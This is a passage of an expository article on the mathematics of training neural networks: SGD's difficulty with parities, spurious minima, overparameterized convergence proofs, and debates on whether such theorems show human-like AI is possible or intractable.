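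The gradient contains a weak signal from the first step. Suppose a single ReLU, whose weights all start at 1, receives inputs of 1 and −1 and is trained to maximize the average product of its output and the label. The average gradient is larger for the k hidden bits than for the others. The table gives the gradient's size for 31 bits, calculated from the formula for majority votes that Barak and colleagues use, and roughly how many examples it takes to detect the difference.

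| Hidden bits k | Gradient, hidden bit | Gradient, other bit | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | 200,000 |
| 6 | 0.00028 | 0.00006 | 20 million |

Barak and colleagues proved that SGD can use this signal to learn sparse parities with a ReLU network, but their proof requires specially chosen starting weights and batches of about d^k examples. The proof does not explain why batches of one example also worked.

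A simpler network shows where the sudden jump comes from. It multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs with one hidden bit per block. On average, only the weights on the hidden bits change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If these weights all equal w, the rate is w^(k−1). With k = 4 and w = 1 at the start, w reaches 2 at time 0.375 and 10 at time 0.495, and it grows without limit as time approaches 0.5. The predictions stay close to chance until w outweighs the many irrelevant weights, so nearly all the visible improvement comes at the end.

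These successes are consistent with the failure at 30 bits, where a random subset has about 15 members. Running times grew like d raised to a power that increases with k, and that power was higher on larger problems. If some of the labels are wrong, plain Gaussian elimination also fails, and researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows in this way.

### Building the learning algorithm into the network

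Gaussian elimination uses each example exactly, whereas the average gradient combines them all. SGD with one example per step doesn't combine them, and Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that this makes it universal in principle. For every learning problem that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time from random examples, they construct a polynomial-size network with specific starting weights that, when trained by SGD, predicts almost as well as that algorithm.

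The starting weights don't depend on the target function, but they contain the learning algorithm. Some parts of the network run this algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon design them so that training leaves them unchanged. Other weights serve as memory. The network's computations determine the derivatives for these weights so that each SGD step stores the right information in them. For parity, the built-in algorithm can be Gaussian elimination.

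Full gradient descent cannot learn parities efficiently if each step includes a little random noise. Abbe and Sandon proved that, for large enough d, a network of polynomial size needs at least 2^(d/10) steps to learn parities on d bits noticeably better than chance, whatever its starting weights and even if the variance of the noise is only 2^(−d/10). That is only 8 steps for 30 bits, but about a billion for 300. Gaussian elimination would still work with noise that small in the labels, because rounding would remove it.

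Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that SGD with larger batches can also imitate any efficient learner if the gradient is precise enough. For batches of b examples, rounding the gradient to steps finer than 1/(8b) is sufficient, which means about ten binary digits for a batch of 100. With much coarser rounding, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm, which uses only approximate averages over the data.

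Precision matters because a precise enough gradient lets the algorithm count examples exactly. Suppose a gradient step gives the share of a batch of 100 examples that has some property, with an error below 1/200. The true share is a multiple of 1/100, so rounding recovers it exactly. If every step uses the same batch, the algorithm can measure what share of the inputs begins with 1, then with 10, then with 101, until only one example matches, and then determine that example's remaining bits. A variation handles a new batch at each step. Even full gradient descent on a million examples can do this with about 23 binary digits of precision.

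These constructions don't help an engineer who trains an ordinary network from random weights. The designer has to know a learning algorithm that works and build it into the network, and could just as well run that algorithm directly. Abbe and colleagues say that their constructions look nothing like current deep learning. They suggest studying more natural starting weights, since even the mild requirement that the network's output start near zero can reduce what gradient descent can learn.

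### Ordinary stochastic gradient descent

Statistical-query bounds are the usual evidence that gradient descent fails on a problem, but they allow worst-case errors in the averages an algorithm receives. In real SGD, the errors come from the random choice of examples. The difference matters because Abbe and Sandon's network learns parities, which no efficient statistical-query algorithm can do. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) therefore analyses plain SGD, with one example per step and no added noise.

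Their main example is a periodic neuron, a continuous analogue of parity that computes sin(u·x), where u is a hidden vector of length √d and x consists of d Gaussian inputs. The network sums polynomially many units and starts from random weights. When d is large enough, its error stays extremely close to the starting value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps, with high probability. That is about 22,000 steps for a thousand inputs and 10^43 for a million. This holds even if the units are sines, in which case a single unit with the right weights would match the target.

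In the proof, each SGD step adds a multiple of the current input x to a unit's weight vector. Because the average gradient is tiny, these steps behave almost like a random walk with no preferred direction. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the walk's displacement and the hidden vector u is typically about 1/√d, so the weight vector never aligns with u.

Barzilai and Shamir also study targets with a fixed hidden direction u and no fast oscillations. If the target has no correlation with polynomials of degree 1 to k − 1, apart from their constant terms, plain SGD needs on the order of d^(k−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. For the function z² exp(−z²), with z = u·x, k is 4, so with a thousand inputs SGD needs about a billion steps, ignoring constants.

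Other recent results still rely on statistical queries. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) hide parities in a document search, where a network has to turn each query into a vector close to those of the right documents. A small network with one hidden layer can do this perfectly, but a statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to beat random retrieval. On real benchmarks, the document vectors usually made it possible to rank at least 95 per cent of the right documents first, but trained networks rarely found more than half. Computational hardness need not be the reason, since on one benchmark training did find weights that fit the examples. Two networks there found over 95 per cent of the right documents for the training queries but less than 25 per cent for new ones.

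Functions other than parity can be hard in the same way. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) constructs N! machines that move between N states as they process a string of symbols. On long random strings, any two machines end in the same state almost exactly as often as they would by chance, so approximate averages barely distinguish them. For N = 20, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 machines.

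### Getting stuck

Gradient descent fails to learn parity because the error surface is almost flat. On other problems the surface has a clear slope, but following it leads to a spurious local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found local minima with nonzero error under conditions that seem ideal for training. The teacher network sums k ReLUs whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the student network, which is trained to match it, sums n ReLUs. The inputs are Gaussian, and the error is the exact average over all inputs, so training is not limited by a lack of data. Copying the teacher's weights would reduce the error to zero.

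They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of sizes up to 20. When it stopped at a clearly positive error, they used high-precision arithmetic to check that the gradient was almost zero and that the surface curved upwards in every direction. These checks, together with a bound on how fast the curvature can change, prove that there is a true local minimum nearby.

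| Size of the student | Teachers for which they proved spurious minima | Result of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| n = k | k = 6 to 20 | Many got stuck, and more as k grew |
| n = k + 1 | k = 8 and k = 10 to 19 | Far fewer got stuck |
| n = k + 2 or more | None | None got stuck |

The same minima exist for nearly all randomly chosen teachers of these sizes when the number of inputs is large. One extra unit does not remove all of these minima. Safran and Shamir caution that networks larger than those they tried might have spurious minima even with two extra units.

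### Intermediate steps

Adding units helps much less when the network is learning parity. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, training time stopped improving once the networks were fairly wide. More informative training examples can help in such cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on images of a single line that slopes up or down. Each example has k images, and its label is the parity of their k slopes. One network scores each image and a second combines the scores. When the training data included the slope of each image as well as the final label, 2,500 steps were enough for good results. With only the final label, training was much slower, and for larger k it made no progress in 20,000 steps. For a related problem, they proved that the signal in the gradient shrinks exponentially with k when the data contains only the final label.

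The same idea applies to a transformer that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose the hidden subset has 16 of 30 bits, and each training example lists the running parity after the second hidden bit, the third, and so on. Each entry is the XOR of two earlier values, which can be input bits or previous results. At most 946 pairs are possible at each step, compared with about a billion possible subsets, so the orthogonality argument no longer shows that the signal is negligible. Barak and colleagues' experiments show that networks, including transformers, can find a hidden pair among 30 bits.

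However, whoever writes down the running parities as worked steps must already know the hidden subset. By contrast, a person can label the slope of a line without knowing how the final label depends on it. If the training data contain only the final answers, the transformer has to discover useful steps by itself, and the original difficulty can return.

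## Why does training usually succeed all the same?

Engineers routinely reach zero training error, although fitting a network to examples is NP-hard in the worst case. They succeed partly because their networks are large. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, the hardness proofs use fewer hidden units than examples. When there are at least as many hidden units as distinct examples, weights that fit the data exist for any labels and are easy to compute.

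### As many units as examples

The exact-fit theorem of Hornik and colleagues uses a staircase along one direction, with one step per example. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a version for ReLUs that leads to a triangular system of linear equations.

Take the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with the arbitrary labels 5, −1 and 4. The projection z = x₁ + 2x₂ puts them at positions 1, 2 and 3. (A random direction practically always works too.) Use three ReLUs that switch on at 0, 1 and 2:

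f(x) = w₁ max(0, z) + w₂ max(0, z − 1) + w₃ max(0, z − 2).

| Point | z | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 5 | w₁ = 5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 2w₁ + w₂ = −1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 4 |

Each equation adds only one unknown, because the later units are still off at that point. The solution is w₁ = 5, w₂ = −11 and w₃ = 11. For n examples with d inputs, the network needs n output weights, n thresholds and d coefficients for the direction. Solving the equations takes about n²/2 multiplications, or roughly a billion for 50,000 examples, which a computer can do in seconds.

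Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, observe more generally that if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, all the hidden weights can be chosen at random and only the output weights trained. Training the output weights is a convex problem, and in general its solution fits every label. Livni and colleagues stress that networks this large will overfit, but they suggest that training may gradually become easier as networks grow. To test this, they labelled random examples with a network of 60 ReLUs and trained networks of 60, 120, 240 and 480 ReLUs to match it. SGD converged much faster with the larger networks.

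Extra units can also help a method that builds a network one unit at a time. Hush objected to such methods because finding the best weights for even one unit can be hard. Livni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using units that square their weighted sums. The weights of the unit that would reduce the error fastest are then the leading eigenvector of a matrix, and standard software can find that eigenvector quickly. To come within ε of the best network with k such units, the method needs on the order of k²/ε units. On a pedestrian-detection task with 100,000 training images, it trained a 40-unit network in much less time than SGD took to train the same network, and with slightly higher accuracy.

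### Fitting random labels

The network with three ReLUs fits its examples but would be a poor predictor, because its output depends on the input only through the arbitrary number z. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks in practical use can also fit data without learning anything general. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random class and ran SGD with the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly after training without weight decay or artificially altered copies of the images.

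| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

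Guessing would get 10 per cent of the labels right. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, and the networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of about 1.3 million random labels from a thousand classes. However, AlexNet failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

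The network in the last row has about one hidden unit for every hundred examples, so the exact-fit theorem does not cover it. But it has 24 weights per example, and SGD found a nearly perfect fit. The hardness theorems allow for data that would make this infeasible, but neither the real images nor the random labels did.

The cryptographic results still apply to large networks. A large enough network can fit any list of ciphertexts and their decrypted bits, but if the cipher is secure, the network will do no better than guessing on new ciphertexts.

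### When the weights barely move

The triangular system and the random hidden layer show that good weights are easy to compute, but engineers train all the layers by gradient descent. For very wide networks, theorists have proved that this works too. Jacot and colleagues introduced the theory in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), for networks of infinite width. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a version for a finite number m of ReLUs, with the output

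f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

Each aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, while gradient descent adjusts the vectors wⱼ from random starting values.

Suppose the output on some example has to change by 1. If each unit's weighted sum shifts by about 1/√m in the right direction, each unit changes the output by about 1/m, and the m units together change it by about 1. With a million units, each weighted sum shifts by only about a thousandth, so hardly any ReLU switches on or off. As long as none does, the output is a linear function of the weights wⱼ, so minimizing the squared error is a convex problem, as in linear regression.

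The tangent kernel describes how training on one example affects the output on another. For examples i and k, its entry Hᵢₖ is the dot product xᵢ·xₖ times the share of units that are on for both. If u is the list of outputs on the examples and y the list of labels, gradient descent with very small steps follows

du/dt = H(y − u).

The smallest eigenvalue of H, written λ, is the slowest rate at which any pattern of errors shrinks. If H stayed constant, the error would fall at least as fast as e^(−λt). Du and colleagues prove that λ is positive in very wide networks if no two inputs are parallel, and that H changes so little during training that the error still goes to zero exponentially fast.

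For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the share of random units that are on for both is (180° − θ)/360°. Each diagonal entry of H is ½, so the two eigenvalues are ½ ± H₁₂.

| Angle between inputs | H₁₂ | Smaller eigenvalue | Larger eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 0.0029 | 0.997 |

Du and colleagues require a width of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) for n examples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ alone is about 10^28. Early results for deep networks required even greater widths. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) proves convergence for a width polynomial in n, but its proof is not optimized to keep the polynomial small. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives that polynomial as n³⁰ and reduces it to n⁴, though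 for fully connected networks its bound also grows exponentially with depth.

Later proofs need far fewer units. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, report that existing proofs under the standard scaling of the weights require a width of n² for deep networks. For networks with one hidden layer, they require the width times the number of inputs to reach n^(5/3).

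| Proof | Width needed | For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, deep | n³⁰ | 10^90 |
| Du and colleagues, one hidden layer | n⁶ | 10^18 |
| *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, deep | n⁴ | 10^12 |
| Later proofs, deep | n² | 1,000,000 |
| Later proofs, one hidden layer | n^(5/3)/d | 1,000 |

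The table leaves out constants and factors that depend on depth or on the data, so it shows how the required sizes grow rather than sizes to use in practice. On CIFAR-10, the last rule would still require about 68 million weights in the first layer, while the 512-unit network that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1.2 million.

Fitting n arbitrary labels takes about n weights in general, and modified training has been proved to converge near that limit. *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks* (2019) proves this for a weighted form of gradient descent, with a number of weights proportional to n. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) shows that n units in the last hidden layer are enough if training starts from suitable weights. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*,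 also choose the starting weights. They need only about √n units per layer, because about n weights connect two layers of that size. However, their condition on the number of weights includes a factor of (log n)⁸, which is about five million for a thousand examples.

### Networks that learn features

If the hidden weights barely change during training, the network keeps the random features it started with and learns only how to combine them. That makes it a linear method, which suffers the curse of dimensionality on Barron's class of functions. Learning a sparse parity also requires the hidden weights to change more, because the weights on the bits that determine the parity have to grow larger than the rest.

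Useful networks depend on learned features more for some tasks than for others. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues passed the images through 32,000 random convolutional filters, solved a linear system for the remaining weights, and classified 83 per cent of the test images correctly. Training all the layers of the small Inception network gave 85.75 per cent. Still, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, write that practical training takes place outside the regime where weights stay nearly fixed. They call it an important open question when such training reaches a global minimum. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, found in experiments that convergence extends well beyond this regime, but described the evidence there as fragmentary or empirical.

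Tsipory and colleagues prove convergence without keeping the weights near their starting values. They add random noise and weight decay to gradient descent, and show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is very likely to stay large enough even if the weights move far. Their proof needs a width of about n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks, which is more than is needed in the proofs that confine the weights. The noise keeps the training error from reaching zero, but for one hidden layer they prove that switching it off later can bring the error down to zero, with high probability under suitable conditions. In their experiments with one hidden layer, noisy training turned the network's gradients well away from their initial directions, so the network had left the nearly linear regime.

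Other results beyond this regime give weaker guarantees. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) consider infinitely many hidden units and prove that if training converges, it reaches a global minimum, but they do not prove that it converges. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one very wide block near the output and allows larger steps than the kernel theory, but it guarantees only that training gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a global minimum.

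Dana and colleagues need very few units because they assume that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. For a thousand such examples, 47 ReLUs are enough for gradient descent to reach zero error with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Each example needs at least one unit that is on for it and whose output weight has the same sign as its label. A random unit meets both conditions with probability ¼, so the chance that none of the 47 does so for a given example is about one in 750,000. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, correcting one example hardly disturbs the others, and the unit each example needs stays on.

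The theorem also requires each output weight to start at least as large as the length of the unit's input weight vector, which the PyTorch library's default settings do not ensure. Examples with random inputs are close enough to perpendicular if each has at least on the order of n² inputs, where n is the number of examples. For a thousand examples, that is about a million inputs. With so many inputs, linear regression could also fit the labels. The theorem thus explains why gradient descent doesn't get stuck on easy data, but it doesn't cover the data in Blum and Rivest's reduction, which have more examples than inputs.

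### An equivalent convex problem

In 2020 Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen proved that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and weight decay is equivalent to a convex problem, provided the network is wide enough. For n examples, n + 1 hidden units are enough.

Each unit contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the output and ½(a² + |w|²) to the penalty. We can again rescale w and a without changing the output, and the smallest penalty this allows is |a||w|. This is the length of the vector v = |a|w, so only v and the sign of a matter. If two units have the same sign and are on for the same examples, we can replace them with one unit whose vector is the sum of theirs. The output on the examples stays the same, and the penalty does not rise because the length of the new vector is at most the sum of the two old lengths. We therefore need at most one vector for each combination of sign and "on"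 and "off" pattern.

The convex problem includes the vectors for all possible patterns at once. It minimizes the squared error plus the total length of the vectors, under linear inequalities that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. Unlike in Arora and colleagues' algorithm, the number of units does not appear in the exponent of the running time, because solving the problem determines which vectors are zero.

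The number of patterns depends on the rank r of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For n examples, it grows roughly like (n/r)^r. A hundred examples in general position have 200 patterns if the rank is 2, but about 4 × 10^12 if it is 10. The method runs in polynomial time for a fixed rank, but takes exponential time when the rank grows with the number of inputs, as it does in the reductions for networks with a few ReLUs. Froese and Hertrich's hardness result for two inputs is also consistent with the polynomial running time, because their problem limits the number of units, whereas the convex method may return a network with more. Using only a random sample of the patterns saves time, but the result is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

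### Success on new data

Guarantees that hold for any labels also hold for random ones, so they cannot by themselves explain good predictions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) draws this lesson from the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

Tsipory and colleagues use the same point to show what a convergence theorem for noisy training can promise. They start from a bound by Harel and colleagues, under which the expected error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most

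√((βL₀ + ln(n/δ)) / 2n),

where L₀ is the average error before training, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and β grows as the noise gets weaker. For a million examples, L₀ = 0.5, β = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.05. If the labels are random, the error on new examples must be high, so at this noise level the training error must be high as well. A theorem that guarantees a low training error for every set of labels therefore needs β to be at least of order n, and for such weak noise the bound no longer shrinks as n grows. To guarantee low training error and good predictions at stronger noise levels, a theorem has to assume something about the labels.

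One natural assumption is that similar inputs tend to have similar labels. In the kernel table, two inputs one degree apart have eigenvalues of 0.997 and 0.0029. If the network starts with an output of zero, the error shrinks at the rate set by the larger eigenvalue when the labels are equal, and about 350 times more slowly when they are opposite. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) relates the speed of training to this kind of match between labels and kernel. Structure in the labels can also reduce the required width. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved that, for a standard classification error, a width that grows like a power of log n is enough. Tsipory and colleagues cite this result as an example of a theorem that assumes structure in the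 labels.

Targets with small weights are provably learnable too. Livni and colleagues consider one hidden layer of sigmoids in which the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most L. If the target's output is bounded away from zero, an algorithm can learn its sign in polynomial time for any fixed L and any distribution of inputs. The algorithm replaces the sigmoids with polynomials, then fits a linear model to products of the inputs. It is impractical because even for L = 3, the bound on its running time includes the number of inputs to the power 55. If L may grow in proportion to the number of inputs, learning is hard under cryptographic assumptions. Compositional sparsity explains why a small network may suffice, but not how to find its weights.

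A benign input distribution is not enough to make learning easy. Networks with many hidden units remain hard to learn from Gaussian inputs with slightly noisy labels, and gradient descent fails to learn parities of many bits even when the inputs are uniformly random. Any explanation based on benign data therefore needs assumptions about the labels as well as the inputs.

The third explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This tendency has been proved for linear models. Suppose a model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to output 5 on the input (1, 2). The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both work. Gradient descent from zero changes the weights only by multiples of the input (1, 2), so it arrives at (1, 2), the shortest solution. On the new input (0, 1), that solution outputs 2, while (5, 0) outputs 0.

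Zhang and colleagues found that shortest solutions can work well on new data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a kernel method with no explicit penalty on the weights had a test error of 1.2 per cent. But the length of a solution does not predict its test error. After they transformed the images with wavelets, the length rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell to 0.6 per cent.

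A similar bias applies to very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, since they behave like linear models. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that theorems about such networks may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn features. For networks that do learn features, theorists have proved particular biases in restricted settings, such as perpendicular inputs. They conjecture, but have not proved, that gradient descent is generally biased toward functions that predict well on natural data.

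## Do these theorems show what AI can or cannot do?

Some people cite universal approximation as evidence that a large enough network could do anything a person can do. Others argue that human-like AI is out of reach because the weights are too hard to find.

### From universal approximation to intelligence

The optimistic argument is that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, and a large enough network can approximate any function, so some network behaves intelligently. This wording follows Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who oppose the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* and attribute it to "connectionists" without naming any.

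The theorem requires a fixed function, while a person may answer the same question differently on different days. A fixed function can represent this variation if its input includes everything said before and its output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, as it is in a language model.

For text of limited length, the claim is true but nearly trivial. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. A table with one entry per text could also represent any behaviour on them, but nobody could build that either. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) different settings, but there are 2^(10^470) ways to assign a yes or no to every text. Any network that fits into a computer can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. A network that matches a person on every text of 100 tokens could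 still behave in any way on longer ones.

A better argument replaces "any function" with "any function that a program can compute in a reasonable number of steps". A program that takes T steps needs a network of size only about T², so if such a program could compute human behaviour, a network of feasible size may be able to reproduce it. But the approximation theorems are not evidence for that assumption about people, and even if it is true, the argument shows only that suitable weights exist.

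*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses universal approximation more modestly, to classify sceptics' claims about language models. Guerzhoy distinguishes claims that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computation at all. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack the world models that human-level language requires. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim about learning, since large networks can probably represent a world model. He finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are also claims about learnability.

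Some sceptics make claims about what neural networks can represent. Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", often compared them to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may lie too far back. Universal approximation is a good reason to doubt that neural networks share the limits of such simple models.

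### Learning in a changing world

Landgrebe and Smith accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human, is impossible because nobody can learn or even specify the right function. They object that the theorem doesn't show how to find the weights, that it covers only a compact region while natural environments are open and changing, and that it assumes a stable target function.

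Landgrebe and Smith's main argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They take a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in each round. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 131 times the stake. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 has only 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, of the stake left.

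The usual guarantees for machine learning assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their environment are non-ergodic, so new cases will always come from a different distribution, and good results in training don't guarantee good results on them.

But non-ergodic processes can be easy to learn. In the gamble, the two factors and their probabilities never change, so someone who watches a few hundred rounds can estimate them well and predict the whole distribution of wealth many rounds later. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalize to real complex systems. If so, the obstacle must be that those systems have no stable regularity to learn from, which is a stronger claim than non-ergodicity and needs its own evidence. They also infer impossibility from the lack of a guarantee. When the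 distribution changes, the standard bounds no longer apply, but a predictor may still do well if what it has learned carries over.

They also reject the argument that a universal computer can simulate a brain because, by a principle of the physicist David Deutsch, it can simulate every finite physical system. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the equations and starting state of some 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but training a network requires examples of behaviour instead. Whether those examples are enough is again the question of learnability.

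### A proof that human-like AI is intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further than Landgrebe and Smith and offer a formal proof. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, and they ask how hard it would be for an engineer, "Dr. Ingenia", to reproduce it by learning from data.

In their problem, AI-by-Learning, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is one of a finite set B. In each situation, the behaviours in a smaller set B_s count as human-like. The engineer can draw as many noise-free pairs of situations and behaviours as time allows from a distribution D, using any method. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

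Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) by which the program must beat guessing only has to be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. The engineer may fail to find such a program most of the time, as long as the probability of finding one is not negligible. If two of eight behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeds 25.01 per cent of the time meets the requirement.

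Their "Ingenia Theorem" states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. We receive random examples labeled 0 or 1 and must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one does: either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues run the supposed learner on the examples several times with K = k, test each resulting program on new examples, and choose the first case if any program clearly beats chance. A fast learner would let them solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible if randomized algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

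This argument depends on the length limit. In the second case, a program longer than k might still predict the labels well, so a learner allowed to return longer programs could succeed in both cases, and its success wouldn't show which case holds. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover training a network much larger than the smallest one that would work. Van Rooij and colleagues note that engineers can buy more memory, but treat this as a new instance of the problem with a larger K.

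*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. The informal argument takes D to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The proof shows that no efficient learner can learn all such distributions, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy also points out that it was already well known that some efficiently computable functions are unlearnable.

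Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human-like intelligence with the classification of ImageNet images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would make that task intractable too, although networks have learned it. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones by their average intensity. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. The formula might have at most two variables in each condition, and a fast algorithm can solve every formula of that kind.

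Protein folding may be a natural example of the same distinction. It is NP-hard in general, but *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* attributes the success of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, to the small and regular set of proteins that evolution has kept.

One possible defence of the proof is that it restricts D to distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues imply this restriction is significant. Human behaviour meets it if people are computers of limited speed, but so do strings of symbols that no human would produce, and a problem that is hard for the whole class need not be hard for each member. The appendix to van Rooij and colleagues' paper requires a learner that works "regardless of the distribution", which makes the proof valid but turns AI-by-Learning into the problem of learning almost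 anything.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. A repair might instead rely on people's ability to carry out algorithms, including encryption. If people encrypt messages with a secret key, no efficient learner can predict the ciphertexts without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure is neither natural nor interesting, and that another person without the key would also fail. If the data include the intermediate steps that people write down, the task may become much easier, as it did for parity. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved that human behaviour is learnable.

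Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Anyone who says that a search is bound to succeed needs an argument that it can finish in a realistic time, and universal approximation does not provide one. However, the lack of a proof that the search will succeed is not evidence that it will fail.

### What AI systems can refute

The standard in AI-by-Learning is so low that one can test whether particular kinds of human behaviour are hard in its sense. The CIFAR-10 labels record how people classified pictures of 24,576 bits each. Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on this data, and it did far better than chance on new pictures. This shows that this kind of human behaviour is not among the hard cases, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns arbitrary distributions.

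Van Rooij and colleagues would not count such a narrow task. They mean capacities such as language and reasoning, which apply to an unlimited range of situations, and they predict that AI will remain wrong in exponentially many of them. An AI could fit that prediction and still perform very well. A program that is right in 99 per cent of 2^100 situations is still wrong in about 10^28. They also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Stricter tests may well uncover differences between AI and people, but they would support applying the theorem to human behaviour only if they showed performance close to chance.

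The theorem also doesn't address how a system learns, since it concerns only how well the finished program performs. A system could match human answers without learning them as humans do. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026) argued that current models still could not learn as humans do, and proposed an architecture that switches between learning by observation and learning by action.

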